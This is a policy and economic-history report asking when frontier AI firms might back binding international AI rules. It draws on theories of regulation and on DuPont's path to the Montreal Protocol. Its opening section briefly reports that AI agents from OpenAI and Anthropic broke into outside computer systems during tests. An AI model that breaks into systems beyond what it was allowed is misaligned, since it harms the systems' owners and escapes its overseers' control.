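# Conditions under which frontier AI firms might again favor binding international rules

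## What binding rules are and what counts as favoring them

Binding international rules on artificial intelligence would be duties that states accept by treaty, or by an equivalent legal instrument, and then enforce on companies. As of December 2026, no treaty sets such duties for the companies that develop the most capable AI models. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and lets each member state choose how to deal with private companies. In 2023, leading AI developers proposed an international regulator for the most capable systems, but by 2025 most of them preferred lighter rules. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic asked the US Congress for laws that would bind them, after AI agents from both companies had broken into outside computer systems during tests, but neither company has clearly asked for a treaty.

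These two companies belong to a small group of frontier AI firms, which train models at or near the highest level of capability. The American members are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google, Meta and xAI (founded by Elon Musk). Their closest competitors are Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. Several of these release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and adapt. A few developers are based elsewhere, such as Mistral in France, and Google's AI laboratory has its head office in London. For most purposes, though, a treaty on frontier AI would have to work in both the United States and China, because nearly all the leading developers are based there.

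### How a treaty reaches a company

A company is almost never a party to a treaty. Governments negotiate the text, and each consents to it under its own constitution. In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty, though presidents also conclude international agreements by other routes. Each government then passes any laws it needs to meet its obligations, and companies must follow those laws, which a domestic agency enforces. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, for example, every member state agrees to make the banned activities crimes under its own law. A private chemical plant that handles certain substances reports to its government, which reports to the treaty organization in The Hague.

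In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged Congress to stop AI developers from using their latest models to train future ones for 60 to 90 days, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. As an American statute, that waiting period would restrict OpenAI and Google but not DeepSeek. To make it a binding international rule, the United States and China would each have to promise the other to impose it, and China would have to write it into its own law. Each would also need a way to verify that the other was complying. If DeepSeek then broke the rule and the Chinese government did nothing about it, the United States would have a complaint against the Chinese state, since DeepSeek itself would have promised the United States nothing.

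Rules can also bind a company whose own government has not agreed to them. In a commentary summarized by PYMNTS in *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr suggest that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil, together with EU member states, make access to their combined markets conditional on testing before release and independent audits. If a treaty set those conditions, OpenAI would have to meet them to sell in those countries, even if the United States never signed. The treaty would influence a firm only as much as the firm valued those markets, and it would affect what the firm sells more than what it trains at home. The idea has some political backing, since more than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for an international AI agency. LaForge and Orr want a common agenda ready for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

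### Four kinds of support

A firm that says it wants AI "governed" may be backing any of four things. They differ in who owes the duty, who can end it, and whether it also applies to foreign competitors.

| Kind of support | Who owes a duty | Who can end it | Does it reach foreign competitors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | The company, by its own promise | The company | Only if they make the same promise |
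| Binding national law | Every company the law covers | That country's legislature or courts | Only for what they do in that country |
| Non-binding international coordination | No company, and no state in any enforceable way | Any government that takes part | No |
| Binding international rules | States, which impose it on companies by law | A state, by leaving under the treaty's terms | Yes, in every member state |

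In September 2026, Anthropic made a voluntary commitment to give outside evaluators, such as the testing organization METR, ongoing access to the company much like an employee's (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). OpenAI made the same commitment soon after. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits both companies with letting evaluators in but finds that neither has delivered the full access it promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. The companies can largely decide for themselves whether to expand or reduce that access.

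OpenAI is the clearest case of a firm favoring binding national law. On September 9, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation", according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Under such regulation, duties depend on what a model can do. His proposal includes testing standards, independent assessments, security requirements and incident reporting. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* described this as a reversal for a company that had resisted regulation.

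However, a company can support a bill without supporting a binding duty. OpenAI also endorsed California's SB 813, under which the state will set criteria for designating independent evaluators of AI risk. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) points out that the law does not itself oblige any developer to hire one. European Union law counts as national law here, even though it covers 27 countries, because a company deals with the EU as a single jurisdiction and states outside the EU have no obligations under its law.

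In September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to a non-binding form of international coordination, which the Trump administration called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. According to the two official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026), the governments will use the dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and will add a communication channel for incidents. Neither quoted passage requires companies to do anything. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an even looser understanding, saying that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. The written statements after the talks did not mention this agreement,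 according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

The most recent example of a frontier AI firm favoring binding international rules is from May 2023, when OpenAI's leaders proposed an authority modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It could have inspected AI systems and required audits for any project above a set threshold of capability or resources. Only states could create a body with such powers, and they would need a treaty or something very like one.

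### Why a call for national law does not count, and "global cooperation" does not either

A firm's support for strict law at home does not show that it favors a treaty, because the two can serve quite different strategies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues for American legislation, for pacing (deliberately slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up), and for staying ahead of China. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and he supports three bills that would tighten those controls. He considers a full pause undesirable partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A firm that reasons like this wants to use some of its country's lead to give safety work more time. A treaty that put the same limits on both countries might protect that lead or give it away,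 depending on the terms.

NDTV reports that critics close to the White House say the companies are lobbying for rules that protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors. OpenAI responds that the rules should apply only to the handful of companies with the most powerful models and should not restrict open models. If the critics are right, a national law would give the firms much of what they want, leaving them little reason to seek a treaty.

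A call for "global cooperation" is an even weaker signal, because governments can cooperate without taking on any legal obligation. On September 23 Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, addressed the UN Security Council. ABC News covered this under the headline *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026), and Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, reported that Altman called for global standards. Standards can be law, but many are technical documents that companies adopt voluntarily.

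The written statements are no firmer. In his September essay, Amodei wanted democratic governments to "attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent this is possible". In his November essay, he praised the White House for setting up the incident channel with China, which the two governments had announced between the two essays. Lehane wrote that "compatible international standards will be necessary", but countries can make their rules compatible by each writing its own and taking the others' into account. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 21, includes the heading "a mechanism that facilitates complementary national and international frontier standards", which could describe either a treaty organization or a committee of national testing institutes.

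The hardest statement to classify is from November 30. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", superintelligence being AI far more capable than humans. They asked for shared standards, so that cautious laboratories would not be at a disadvantage. They named no law, regulator or treaty, although such a limit seems to require a treaty because it does little good if one large country ignores it. Until they say who would enforce the limit, it seems safer to count this as support for coordination rather than binding rules.

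A firm favors binding international rules if it says publicly that states should owe each other a duty, that national authorities should enforce it, and that the firm itself should be subject to it. The last condition matters because firms often favor restrictions on others, such as export controls on chips for China. A firm makes a turn when it publicly goes from opposing or ignoring binding international rules to supporting them for itself.

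A company's public endorsement of a treaty is fairly weak evidence that it favors binding rules. President Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. As long as that is American policy, a company can endorse a treaty knowing that it will probably never have to obey one. Its lobbying over an actual treaty text would be better evidence than a speech.

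### The five conditions and the DuPont comparison

Five circumstances come up repeatedly as possible causes of a turn.

- A serious incident, whether an accident or a misuse of AI, could persuade executives that their own caution protects nobody while competitors carry on.
- A company that loses its lead, or works in a country that is losing one, may come to prefer a common limit to a race it no longer expects to win.
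- If models become a commodity product, which buyers treat as interchangeable between sellers, price decides and margins shrink, and a firm has less profit to lose from regulation.
- Lawsuits and insurers may make it expensive to operate without a recognized standard of care.
- A company that must obey many different national laws may prefer one international standard to all of them.

Any of these could just as well stop at a national law, or produce no change at all. Anthropic's stated position on liability and on a single standard already goes against the simplest version of the story, in which a firm accepts regulation in exchange for relief from something worse. In passages that thezvi quotes, Amodei rejects broad preemption, the displacement of state laws by a federal one. He argues that a federal law should be primarily a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas.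 He also argues that complying with AI legislation should not shield a company from lawsuits. OpenAI, by contrast, had wanted Congress to act in place of the states, and now says it will support state bills until Congress acts.

The usual comparison is with DuPont, the American chemical company that was the largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and propellants that damage the ozone layer. DuPont resisted regulation for more than a decade, then came out in favor of international limits in 1986, a year before governments adopted them in the Montreal Protocol. Historians still argue over whether new science, the threat of an American law, the prospect of selling substitutes or something else changed the company's position. These explanations overlap a good deal with the conditions that people now propose for AI.

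### The question in December 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic now ask for binding domestic law, a change that a forecaster in 2025 would still have had to predict. The odds of getting such a law have also improved, which The Business Times attributes to large Democratic victories in the midterm elections and growing public concern. The shift does not extend to every frontier firm. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on November 22 warning that humanity could lose control of superintelligence, but VOA reports that he called on AI researchers to change course, which is not a request for law.

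The remaining question is whether firms that want a duty under American law will also want it under a treaty. Firms that expect to be bound by a domestic law have an obvious reason to, since that law could not impose the same duty on their Chinese competitors. But they can also ask Washington to hold those competitors back through tighter export controls, as Amodei was urging Congress to do at the end of November.

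## Why a firm would ask to be regulated, according to economic theory

Economists have several explanations for why a company would ask for a rule that costs it money. In most of them, the rule costs other companies more or keeps them out of the market. In another, the company would accept the cost if its competitors had to bear it too. Most of these economists had American domestic law in mind, so their reasoning needs some adjustment before it applies to a treaty.

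### Rules that keep competitors out

In the best-known account, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation and benefits most from it. He allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, but thought them rare. Stigler thought an industry could use the government's power to coerce, which no company has, to get a cash subsidy, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes for its product, or fix prices.

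George Stigler expected every industry with enough political influence to try to control entry, because a limit on entry protects existing firms, whereas a subsidy attracts new ones that take a share of it. By his figures, American quotas on imported oil cost consumers $5 billion a year, although $2.5 billion in cash would have suited the refiners just as well. Limits on rivals can also be precise. In the early 1930s, when railroads were losing short-haul freight to trucks, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

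A rule can favor large firms over small ones even if it does some good. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the examples of American drug testing, whose costs large companies can handle far better than small innovators can, and the 2010 bank safety rules, which led many smaller banks to close. An AI law that required months of testing before release could have the same effect.

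Regulation also has drawbacks for the industry that asks for it. Official procedures cause delay, outsiders get a say in the industry's decisions, and small firms gain more influence than their market share would give them. Under the oil quotas, for example, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent. An AI company that asks for a treaty would have to expect foreign governments to get a say in the industry's decisions.

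Among the professions Stigler compared, those that worked in a national market, such as engineers and accountants, had no licensing or only partial licensing. He reasoned that regulating one part of a connected market does not work because customers go to the unregulated part. AI models are sold worldwide, so a firm that wanted protection would want rules that apply worldwide.

The small number of frontier AI firms may also make it easier for them to organize. ProMarket (2021) credits the economist Mancur Olson with the idea that small groups of producers organize more easily. But Stigler's evidence was thin. When he tested whether larger and more urban occupations got licensing earlier, more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant, and he admitted that the results were not robust. A later essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among five weaknesses of Stigler's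 article. It seems safer to treat his account as describing one possible motive than as a general law.

### Rules that cost rivals more

A firm can also profit from a rule that raises its own costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, modeled a market with one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. A new product standard makes production more expensive for all of them. The small firms cut their output, the market price rises, and the dominant firm sells at the higher price. It comes out ahead if the price rises by more than its own average cost. If the standard does not change what buyers want, the condition is:

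ΔMC / [1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × εₛ)] > ΔAC

Here ΔMC is the rise in the small firms' marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit), ΔAC is the rise in the dominant firm's average cost, and σ is the dominant firm's market share. The elasticities ε and εₛ measure how strongly the quantity buyers demand and the quantity small firms supply respond to price. Suppose the dominant firm has half the market and both elasticities are 1. A standard that adds $9 to the small firms' marginal cost then raises the price by $3, and the dominant firm gains if its own average cost rises by less than $3. If buyers are more willing to go without the product, so that ε is 4, the price rises by only $1.

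The strategy fails if the rule doesn't raise the costs of the firm's important rivals. If a domestic standard added nothing to a Chinese developer's costs, an American firm would pay to comply while that developer undercut it abroad. The economic model also deals with costs that rise with output, whereas safety tests and audits cost much the same however many customers an AI model has. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals' fixed costs*, extend the theory to fixed costs, which are probably more relevant to AI because a large firm can spread them over far more sales than a small one can.

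### Moral allies and compensated losers

Stigler thought that voters put up with such rules because each of them loses too little to make it worth finding out about a rule and fighting it. Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, added another reason in 1983. His paper *Bootleggers and Baptists* uses the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers support them because they sell more when the legal sellers are shut. The Baptists' campaign gives the law a public justification that the bootleggers could not supply.

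As a government economist, Yandle noticed that industry representatives sometimes feared he would succeed in removing costly rules. He concluded that firms want protection from competition, technological change and losses. He also listed what could change their minds, including new technology, shifts in the cost of labor, materials and capital, and new information about who gains from a rule. His account is therefore more useful than Stigler's for explaining why firms change position, though Yandle called it a "perhaps novel but crude theory" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. In AI, the Baptists would be people worried about catastrophe, and the bootlegger would be a leading developer with a business reason to support the same law.

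Oye and Maxwell (1994), in *Self-Interest and Environmental Management*, used environmental cases to argue that regulation works best when it tangibly benefits those it regulates. They called a situation "Stiglerian" when the regulated firms gain and many other people each bear a small part of the cost. Rules in these situations tend to be stable because the firms defend them. In an "Olsonian" situation, many people each gain a little and a few firms lose a lot, so the firms fight the rule and often weaken it. Governments can then compensate the losers. In an earlier version, *On Reconciling Particularistic and General Interests*, Oye and Maxwell (1993) described this more bluntly as buying off powerful potential losers. They also acknowledged that consumers or would-be entrants may bear the cost in Stiglerian cases.

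Under Olson's theory of collective action, firms would have little reason to lobby for a treaty that slowed all frontier development unless it also protected their market, because they would bear the costs while the benefits were spread across the public. Protection from lawsuits or state laws would be obvious compensation, but Amodei has argued against shielding firms from lawsuits and against most protection from state laws.

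### Slowing down only if the others must

A firm may also want a rule because it would like to slow down but would fall behind if it did so alone. Suppose two equally matched firms each value carrying on at 100 if the other carries on too. If both pause, each gets 110, because both avoid some danger. If only one pauses, it gets 70 and its rival gets 130. Each firm does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, so both carry on and get 100 instead of 110. A rule that made both pause would leave both better off.

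Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), designed a scheme for this problem. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models and notifies the other developers, who pause too. They all resume only after meeting safety thresholds. The scheme could rest on public pressure, an agreement among the firms, a shared auditor, or law. In the voluntary form, nothing enforces the pause by default, and Alaga and Schuett expect some developers to skip the tests because testing delays a release. An agreement among competitors to hold back products may also violate antitrust law. A legal duty would largely avoid both problems, but under a national law a firm would still have to pause while its foreign rivals could continue.

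### A decision rule

The choice between a treaty and its alternatives can be put into a simple formula. It is an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates for any company. Let N be what the firm is worth to those who run it if there is no new rule, D its worth under a strict national rule, and T its worth under a treaty. Let p be the probability of the national rule if there is no treaty. Without a treaty, the firm can expect (1 − p)N + pD. It prefers the treaty when

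T > (1 − p)N + pD

As long as N is larger than D, this is the same as

p > (N − T) / (N − D)

The right-hand side is a threshold: the firm wants the treaty only if it thinks a national rule is more likely than that.

| Case | N | D | T | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 60 | 80 | 0.5 |
| Carrying on without rules is worth less | 85 | 60 | 80 | 0.2 |
| The national rule is stricter | 100 | 50 | 80 | 0.4 |
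| The treaty leaves out foreign rivals | 100 | 60 | 65 | 0.875 |

In the last case, the treaty is barely better for the firm than the national rule, so the firm would want the treaty only if it were almost certain that the national rule was coming. If T were below D, it would never want the treaty. If T were above N, as in the example of the two firms that both want to pause, it would want the treaty even if it expected no national rule. DuPont seems to have reasoned similarly, since *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that its officials preferred a weakened treaty to stricter American rules.

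The formula leaves out a cheaper option, making the national rule less likely. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1999), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, argue that firms can use voluntary restraint to head off political action when organizing is costly for consumers. At the starting values, a firm that puts p at 0.6 expects 76 without a treaty and prefers the treaty's 80. If voluntary commitments cut p to 0.4, the firm expects 84 before paying for them, so commitments that cost less than 4 beat the treaty. A growing threat of national law may therefore lead firms to make more voluntary commitments before any of them support a treaty.

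### What the five conditions change

| Condition | Main effect | What could cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incident | Raises p; lowers D if the resulting law is harsh | Promises that persuade legislators to wait |
| Loss of a lead | Lowers N | A treaty that fixes the firm or its country in second place, which lowers T |
| Shrinking margins | Lowers N | Margins that shrink just as much under a treaty |
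| Legal liability | Lowers N | Courts that award the same damages against firms that comply |
| Many national laws | Raises p and lowers D | A treaty that adds to those laws without replacing any |

Liability pushes a firm toward a treaty only if complying with the treaty helps the firm in court. If lawsuits take 15 from N, D and T alike, the threshold stays at 0.5, because only the differences between the values matter. Similarly, a firm that must comply with many national laws gains from a treaty only if governments agree to drop or align their own requirements.

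Similarly, shrinking margins may not make a firm more willing to accept regulation, because price competition would continue under a treaty. If competition takes 15 percent off all three values, they become 85, 51 and 68, and the threshold is still 0.5. The argument that a firm with little profit left has little to lose from regulation assumes that only N falls, from 100 to 85, which lowers the threshold to 0.2.

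Thin margins matter only if the treaty protects the remaining profit. Regulation usually does this by restricting entry or output, which reduces competition and increases returns (Cato Institute 1996). Salop and Scheffman show that even a rule that raises every firm's costs equally can raise the whole industry's profits, provided there are barriers to entry, buyers do not cut back much when prices rise, and marginal costs rise by more than average costs. If a treaty raised T to 90 while N stood at 85, the firm would want it without any threat of national law. A limit on training new models might have this effect, but a duty to run safety tests probably would not, because it adds mostly fixed costs. Open-weight models are another obstacle because anyone who has already downloaded one can keep selling cheap access to it.

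### Profit and belief

A more basic objection is that the people who run AI companies, and many who work there, may care more about the danger than about profit. The formula can allow for this if its values include everything decision makers care about. A founder who saw a one-in-five chance that an unrestrained race would destroy everything of value would lower N from 100 to 80. If the treaty removed the danger and T stayed at 80, that founder would prefer the treaty given any chance of a worse national rule. But an executive who mainly fears that an authoritarian state will build powerful AI first may set T very low if he expects that state to cheat.

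Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company asks for regulation out of concern or self-interest. A company that warns of disaster while training its next model may be insincere, or it may believe that stopping alone would achieve nothing. Its own explanation is weak evidence, since DuPont's managers also said they had only followed the science. Both motives can exist in one company, with worried employees as the Baptists and investors as the bootleggers.

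The details of what a firm asks for are better evidence of its motives. A firm that wants to burden small competitors should ask for rules that cover them. The rules OpenAI says it wants would not, though they would still cover its closest rivals. The timing of a firm's requests may be even better evidence. If Congress dropped the idea of a national law, a firm that wanted a treaty only because it liked a national law less would lose interest, while a firm whose leaders feared the technology would have at least as much reason to keep asking.

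## DuPont and the Montreal Protocol, 1974 to 1990

DuPont asked for a worldwide limit on CFCs in September 1986. Five years earlier it had resisted American limits and dropped its research on substitutes. What changed between 1981 and 1986 may explain much of why it made the request.

### The aerosol ban

CFCs are stable, cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable. DuPont sold them under the name Freon to makers of refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans, insulating foam and electronics. By the mid-1970s, according to Maxwell and Briscoe, it had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. Producers built their plants near large markets because CFCs cost a lot to transport relative to their price. In this commodity business, DuPont's size gave it a cost advantage.

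In 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California at Irvine, published the hypothesis that CFCs destroy ozone. CFCs are so stable that they drift up into the stratosphere, where they break down and release chlorine. The chlorine converts ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. A thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer and cataracts. Molina and Rowland had predicted the ozone loss from chemistry, and nobody had yet observed it.

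DuPont had itself raised the general question in 1972, when it invited other manufacturers to a meeting on what happened to these gases in the environment. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) reports that 19 companies then formed a panel that eventually paid for at least $20 million of outside research. After Molina and Rowland identified a specific danger, DuPont argued for delay. It told Congress that waiting two or three years for better science was safe and warned that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. It also promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. A critical case study, *Du Pont*, sets this promise beside a July 1975 trade magazine report that the company's chairman had called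 the theory "a science fiction tale".

DuPont's customers began abandoning CFC propellants before the federal government banned them. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large consumer products company, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans. Other brands followed, which put as much as 25 percent of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Oregon banned CFC aerosols, and legislators in a dozen states introduced bills. By the time federal agencies banned nonessential aerosol uses in 1978, almost every American company had already switched to other propellants, according to Andersen and colleagues. Most European governments refused to follow, so Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) in Britain and Atochem in France kept selling CFCs for spray cans.

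Maxwell and Briscoe cite an estimate that DuPont and other US manufacturers lost 20 percent of the global market because of the American ban. Some of that loss probably came from brands and shoppers who had left the market before the ban took effect. The loss left American producers with more capacity than they could use, large customers demanded discounts, and CFC prices stayed flat in real terms for more than a decade.

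### The quiet years

In 1980, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed controls on the remaining uses of CFCs, with a complete ban to follow. The proposal came after the National Academy of Sciences predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy 16 percent of the ozone layer. DuPont helped organize the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and users, to resist the plan.

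The danger to the industry soon passed. Public interest had faded once CFCs were out of spray cans, and the Reagan administration, which took office in 1981, disliked new regulation. In 1982 and 1983 the Academy lowered its forecast of ozone loss to between 2 and 4 percent.

DuPont then stopped paying for research on substitutes. It had spent some $70 million on this work in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. Its scientists had identified several candidates, but all were either too toxic or too expensive, and customers would not pay more while CFCs were legal.

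The company cooperated on some environmental laws in these years. Irving Shapiro, a lawyer who became chief executive in 1974, thought that flat resistance to regulation hurt the chemical industry. Under him, DuPont worked with Congress on the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. In 1980 it broke with its own trade association to support a version of the Superfund law, which made companies pay to clean up abandoned waste sites. So DuPont was used to negotiating over regulation, even without its allies, well before it changed its position on CFCs.

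In a 1986 position statement, DuPont said it had wanted to wait because of its scientific assessment of the risk and because world production of CFCs was no longer growing. Production was about to start growing again.

### The ozone hole and the turn of 1986

In May 1985, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen sharply every spring since at least 1981. Atmospheric models had predicted only a slow decline over many decades. Scientists argued over whether chlorine or some natural process was responsible. The public reacted before the dispute was settled, because a "hole" was much easier to picture than a decline in average ozone.

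By the spring of 1986, environmental groups were demanding immediate cuts. Lee Thomas, the new head of the EPA, said that society could no longer risk experimenting with the atmosphere. His officials claimed publicly that chlorine would keep accumulating unless the world cut CFC production by 85 percent at once.

That June, two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began to review the evidence. They used models and assumptions much like those in a 1985 report by the World Meteorological Organization, and accounted for the growth in production that industry figures now showed. Sales for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than replaced the lost aerosol sales, and the company expected growth of several percent a year to continue indefinitely. Even at 3 percent a year, output doubles in about 24 years. In almost every scenario they tried, growth led to a significant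 loss of ozone. They concluded that the world should hold production at its existing level, and senior management agreed.

Steed and Kevin Fay, the director of the Alliance, also believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first. DuPont tried to persuade the other members of the Alliance to change their position, and waited for the group to announce its change before announcing its own in September 1986.

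DuPont asked for a limit on the growth of CFCs, but still said that the science did not justify an immediate cut. The company understood that even a freeze would have large commercial effects. A manufacturer planning a new line of refrigerators would hesitate to design it around a chemical that might become scarce. Maxwell and Briscoe therefore treat the freeze as the first step toward replacing CFCs altogether. European producers suspected that DuPont had made a breakthrough in substitutes, and they accepted only a limit that left room for some growth.

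### What the treaty required

On September 16, 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol. DuPont's support had not made the agreement certain. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later said the outcome had been in doubt until the last minute. He recalled that President Reagan had unexpectedly overruled members of his own administration to approve the agreement.

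Secondary accounts differ on the schedule. Maxwell and Briscoe, for example, put the 50 percent cut at 2000, but the text in HMSO's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) sets it for July 1998. The table compares the original ceilings with those governments adopted in London in June 1990, as given in UNEP's *Adjustments agreed in 1990 in London* (1990).

| Ceiling on CFC consumption, as a share of the 1986 level | Montreal, 1987: starts | London, 1990: starts |
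|---|---|---|
| 100% | Mid-1989 | Mid-1989 |
| 80% | July 1993 | Step removed |
| 50% | July 1998 | January 1995 |
| 15% | None | January 1997 |
| Zero | None | January 2000 |

The treaty set similar ceilings on production, with some extra allowance, mainly so that producers could supply developing countries. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay their cuts by ten years. Members could also cancel the 50 percent step by a two-thirds vote, provided the countries voting to cancel accounted for at least two-thirds of members' consumption.

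For a producer worried about its competitors, the trade provisions mattered as much as the ceilings. Within a year of the treaty taking effect, each member had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members. Within three years, the members had to list products containing CFCs, and those that did not object to the list then had to ban imports of these products from non-members too. Within five years, they had to decide whether it was feasible to ban imports from non-members of goods made with CFCs but no longer containing them, which could include electronic circuit boards.

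The treaty also covered exports. It defined a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 a member could no longer subtract its exports to non-members. CFCs that a French company sold to a country outside the treaty would then count against France's own allowance. A non-member could avoid the import bans only if the members found that it was complying with the ceilings.

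The rules on entry into force also protected American producers from being restricted while Europeans were free to sell, as had happened after the aerosol ban. The treaty could take effect only after at least eleven states or regional organizations, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, had ratified it. The United States ratified in April 1988, but it would have had no obligations if Europe and Japan had stayed out. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont's support for the treaty depended on assurances from American officials that no provision would give European producers a competitive advantage.

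The text also appealed to DuPont because it covered five CFCs and three halons, which are fire-extinguishing chemicals, but not hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs). HCFCs break down sooner and do less damage to ozone, and the chemical companies planned to sell them as replacements.

### From a 50 percent cut to a phase-out

The scientific case became much stronger just after the signing. Research aircraft over Antarctica found chlorine monoxide, which forms when chlorine destroys ozone, and this tied the hole to chlorine compounds. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent, and by up to 6 percent in winter. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. He and Steed recommended that DuPont curtail production, and in less than a week the company announced that it would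 stop making CFCs entirely.

A DuPont manager, Dwight Bedsole, later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects of the decision that week. This may be true, but the company had been moving toward substitutes for two years, so it had less left to decide. One vice president argued internally that other producers would leave the business first if DuPont hesitated, and he wanted DuPont to get the credit. A manager at ICI was not surprised by the announcement, because he had long been sure that these CFCs would eventually disappear.

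Falkner gives this decision more weight than ICI did. In his view, the panel's findings did not dictate any particular policy, and DuPont could have defended the 50 percent cut as a reasonable compromise, as most industries that used CFCs continued to do. DuPont was the largest producer, and its promise to stop making CFCs made it much harder for anyone else to call a phase-out impossible.

In Germany, Hoechst accepted an eventual phase-out in December 1988, and the following April it set itself a target of 1995. Hoechst and Solvay, the only other German producer, urged their government to seek the same cuts across Europe so that their European competitors would face the same limits. The European Community and the United States both endorsed a phase-out by 2000 before the Protocol's members met in Helsinki in 1989.

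The London revision followed in June 1990. Developing countries, whose use of CFCs was growing, had argued that rich countries had caused the problem and should help pay for the solution. Richer countries agreed to set up a fund but refused to make companies license their technology. That refusal protected DuPont's position in substitutes. The original treaty let members tighten the ceilings by a vote that bound all of them, so the new CFC schedule did not need separate ratification. The schedule came into force on March 7, 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990).

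### Whether the substitutes already existed

In *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Eugénie Dugoua (2023) used patents and scientific articles to test claims made in some accounts that the treaty was easy because substitutes were ready, or that DuPont supported it because it had secretly made a breakthrough. She searched American patents and a large collection of journals for the names of 14 molecules that experts had considered the best candidates to replace CFCs, and found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles that mentioned at least one. Few of these dated from before 1987, and the trend up to then was flat.

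Many kinds of chemical research might have grown after 1987, so Dugoua compared CFC substitutes with hazardous air pollutants, which have similar industrial uses but no connection with the ozone layer. Patents on the substitutes rose by about 400 percent, and articles by about 500 percent, relative to a group of these pollutants with a similar earlier trend. The increase was statistically clear from 1989 for patents and from 1990 for articles.

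That method counts a patent once for each substitute it mentions. In a second test, Dugoua counted each document only once and compared the total with a mix of the other chemicals, weighted to match the substitutes before the treaty. This lowered the estimated increases to about 135 percent for patents and 180 percent for articles. These smaller figures seem safer to quote, and the increases are still large.

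To look for hidden inventions, she counted patents month by month. A company that had kept finished technology secret would have had good reason to file as soon as the treaty was signed, before a competitor did. She found a gradual rise in patents rather than a spike, and most of DuPont's own patents on substitutes came from applications made after 1989. But there was some sign of a head start, because DuPont and its American competitor Allied each applied for patents in the weeks after the signing that later inventors cited heavily.

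Falkner's spending figures also suggest that DuPont did not have a finished substitute at the start of 1988. The company decided to revive its research on substitutes in 1986, before the treaty. It then committed more than $30 million in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989, the largest effort of any producer. In those two years it spent more than it had in the second half of the 1970s, before adjusting for inflation.

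Dugoua's study has limits. Her estimates combine the effects of the 1987 treaty with those of the later amendments, as she acknowledges, and the discoveries of 1988 fall in the same period. To test the alternative explanation that consumers drove the research, she looks separately at six substitutes used only in industrial processes and finds a sharp rise for almost all of them. Her evidence is strong on whether the technology was ready in 1987, but it cannot show how confident DuPont's managers were in 1986 that they would develop it first.

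### Weighing the explanations

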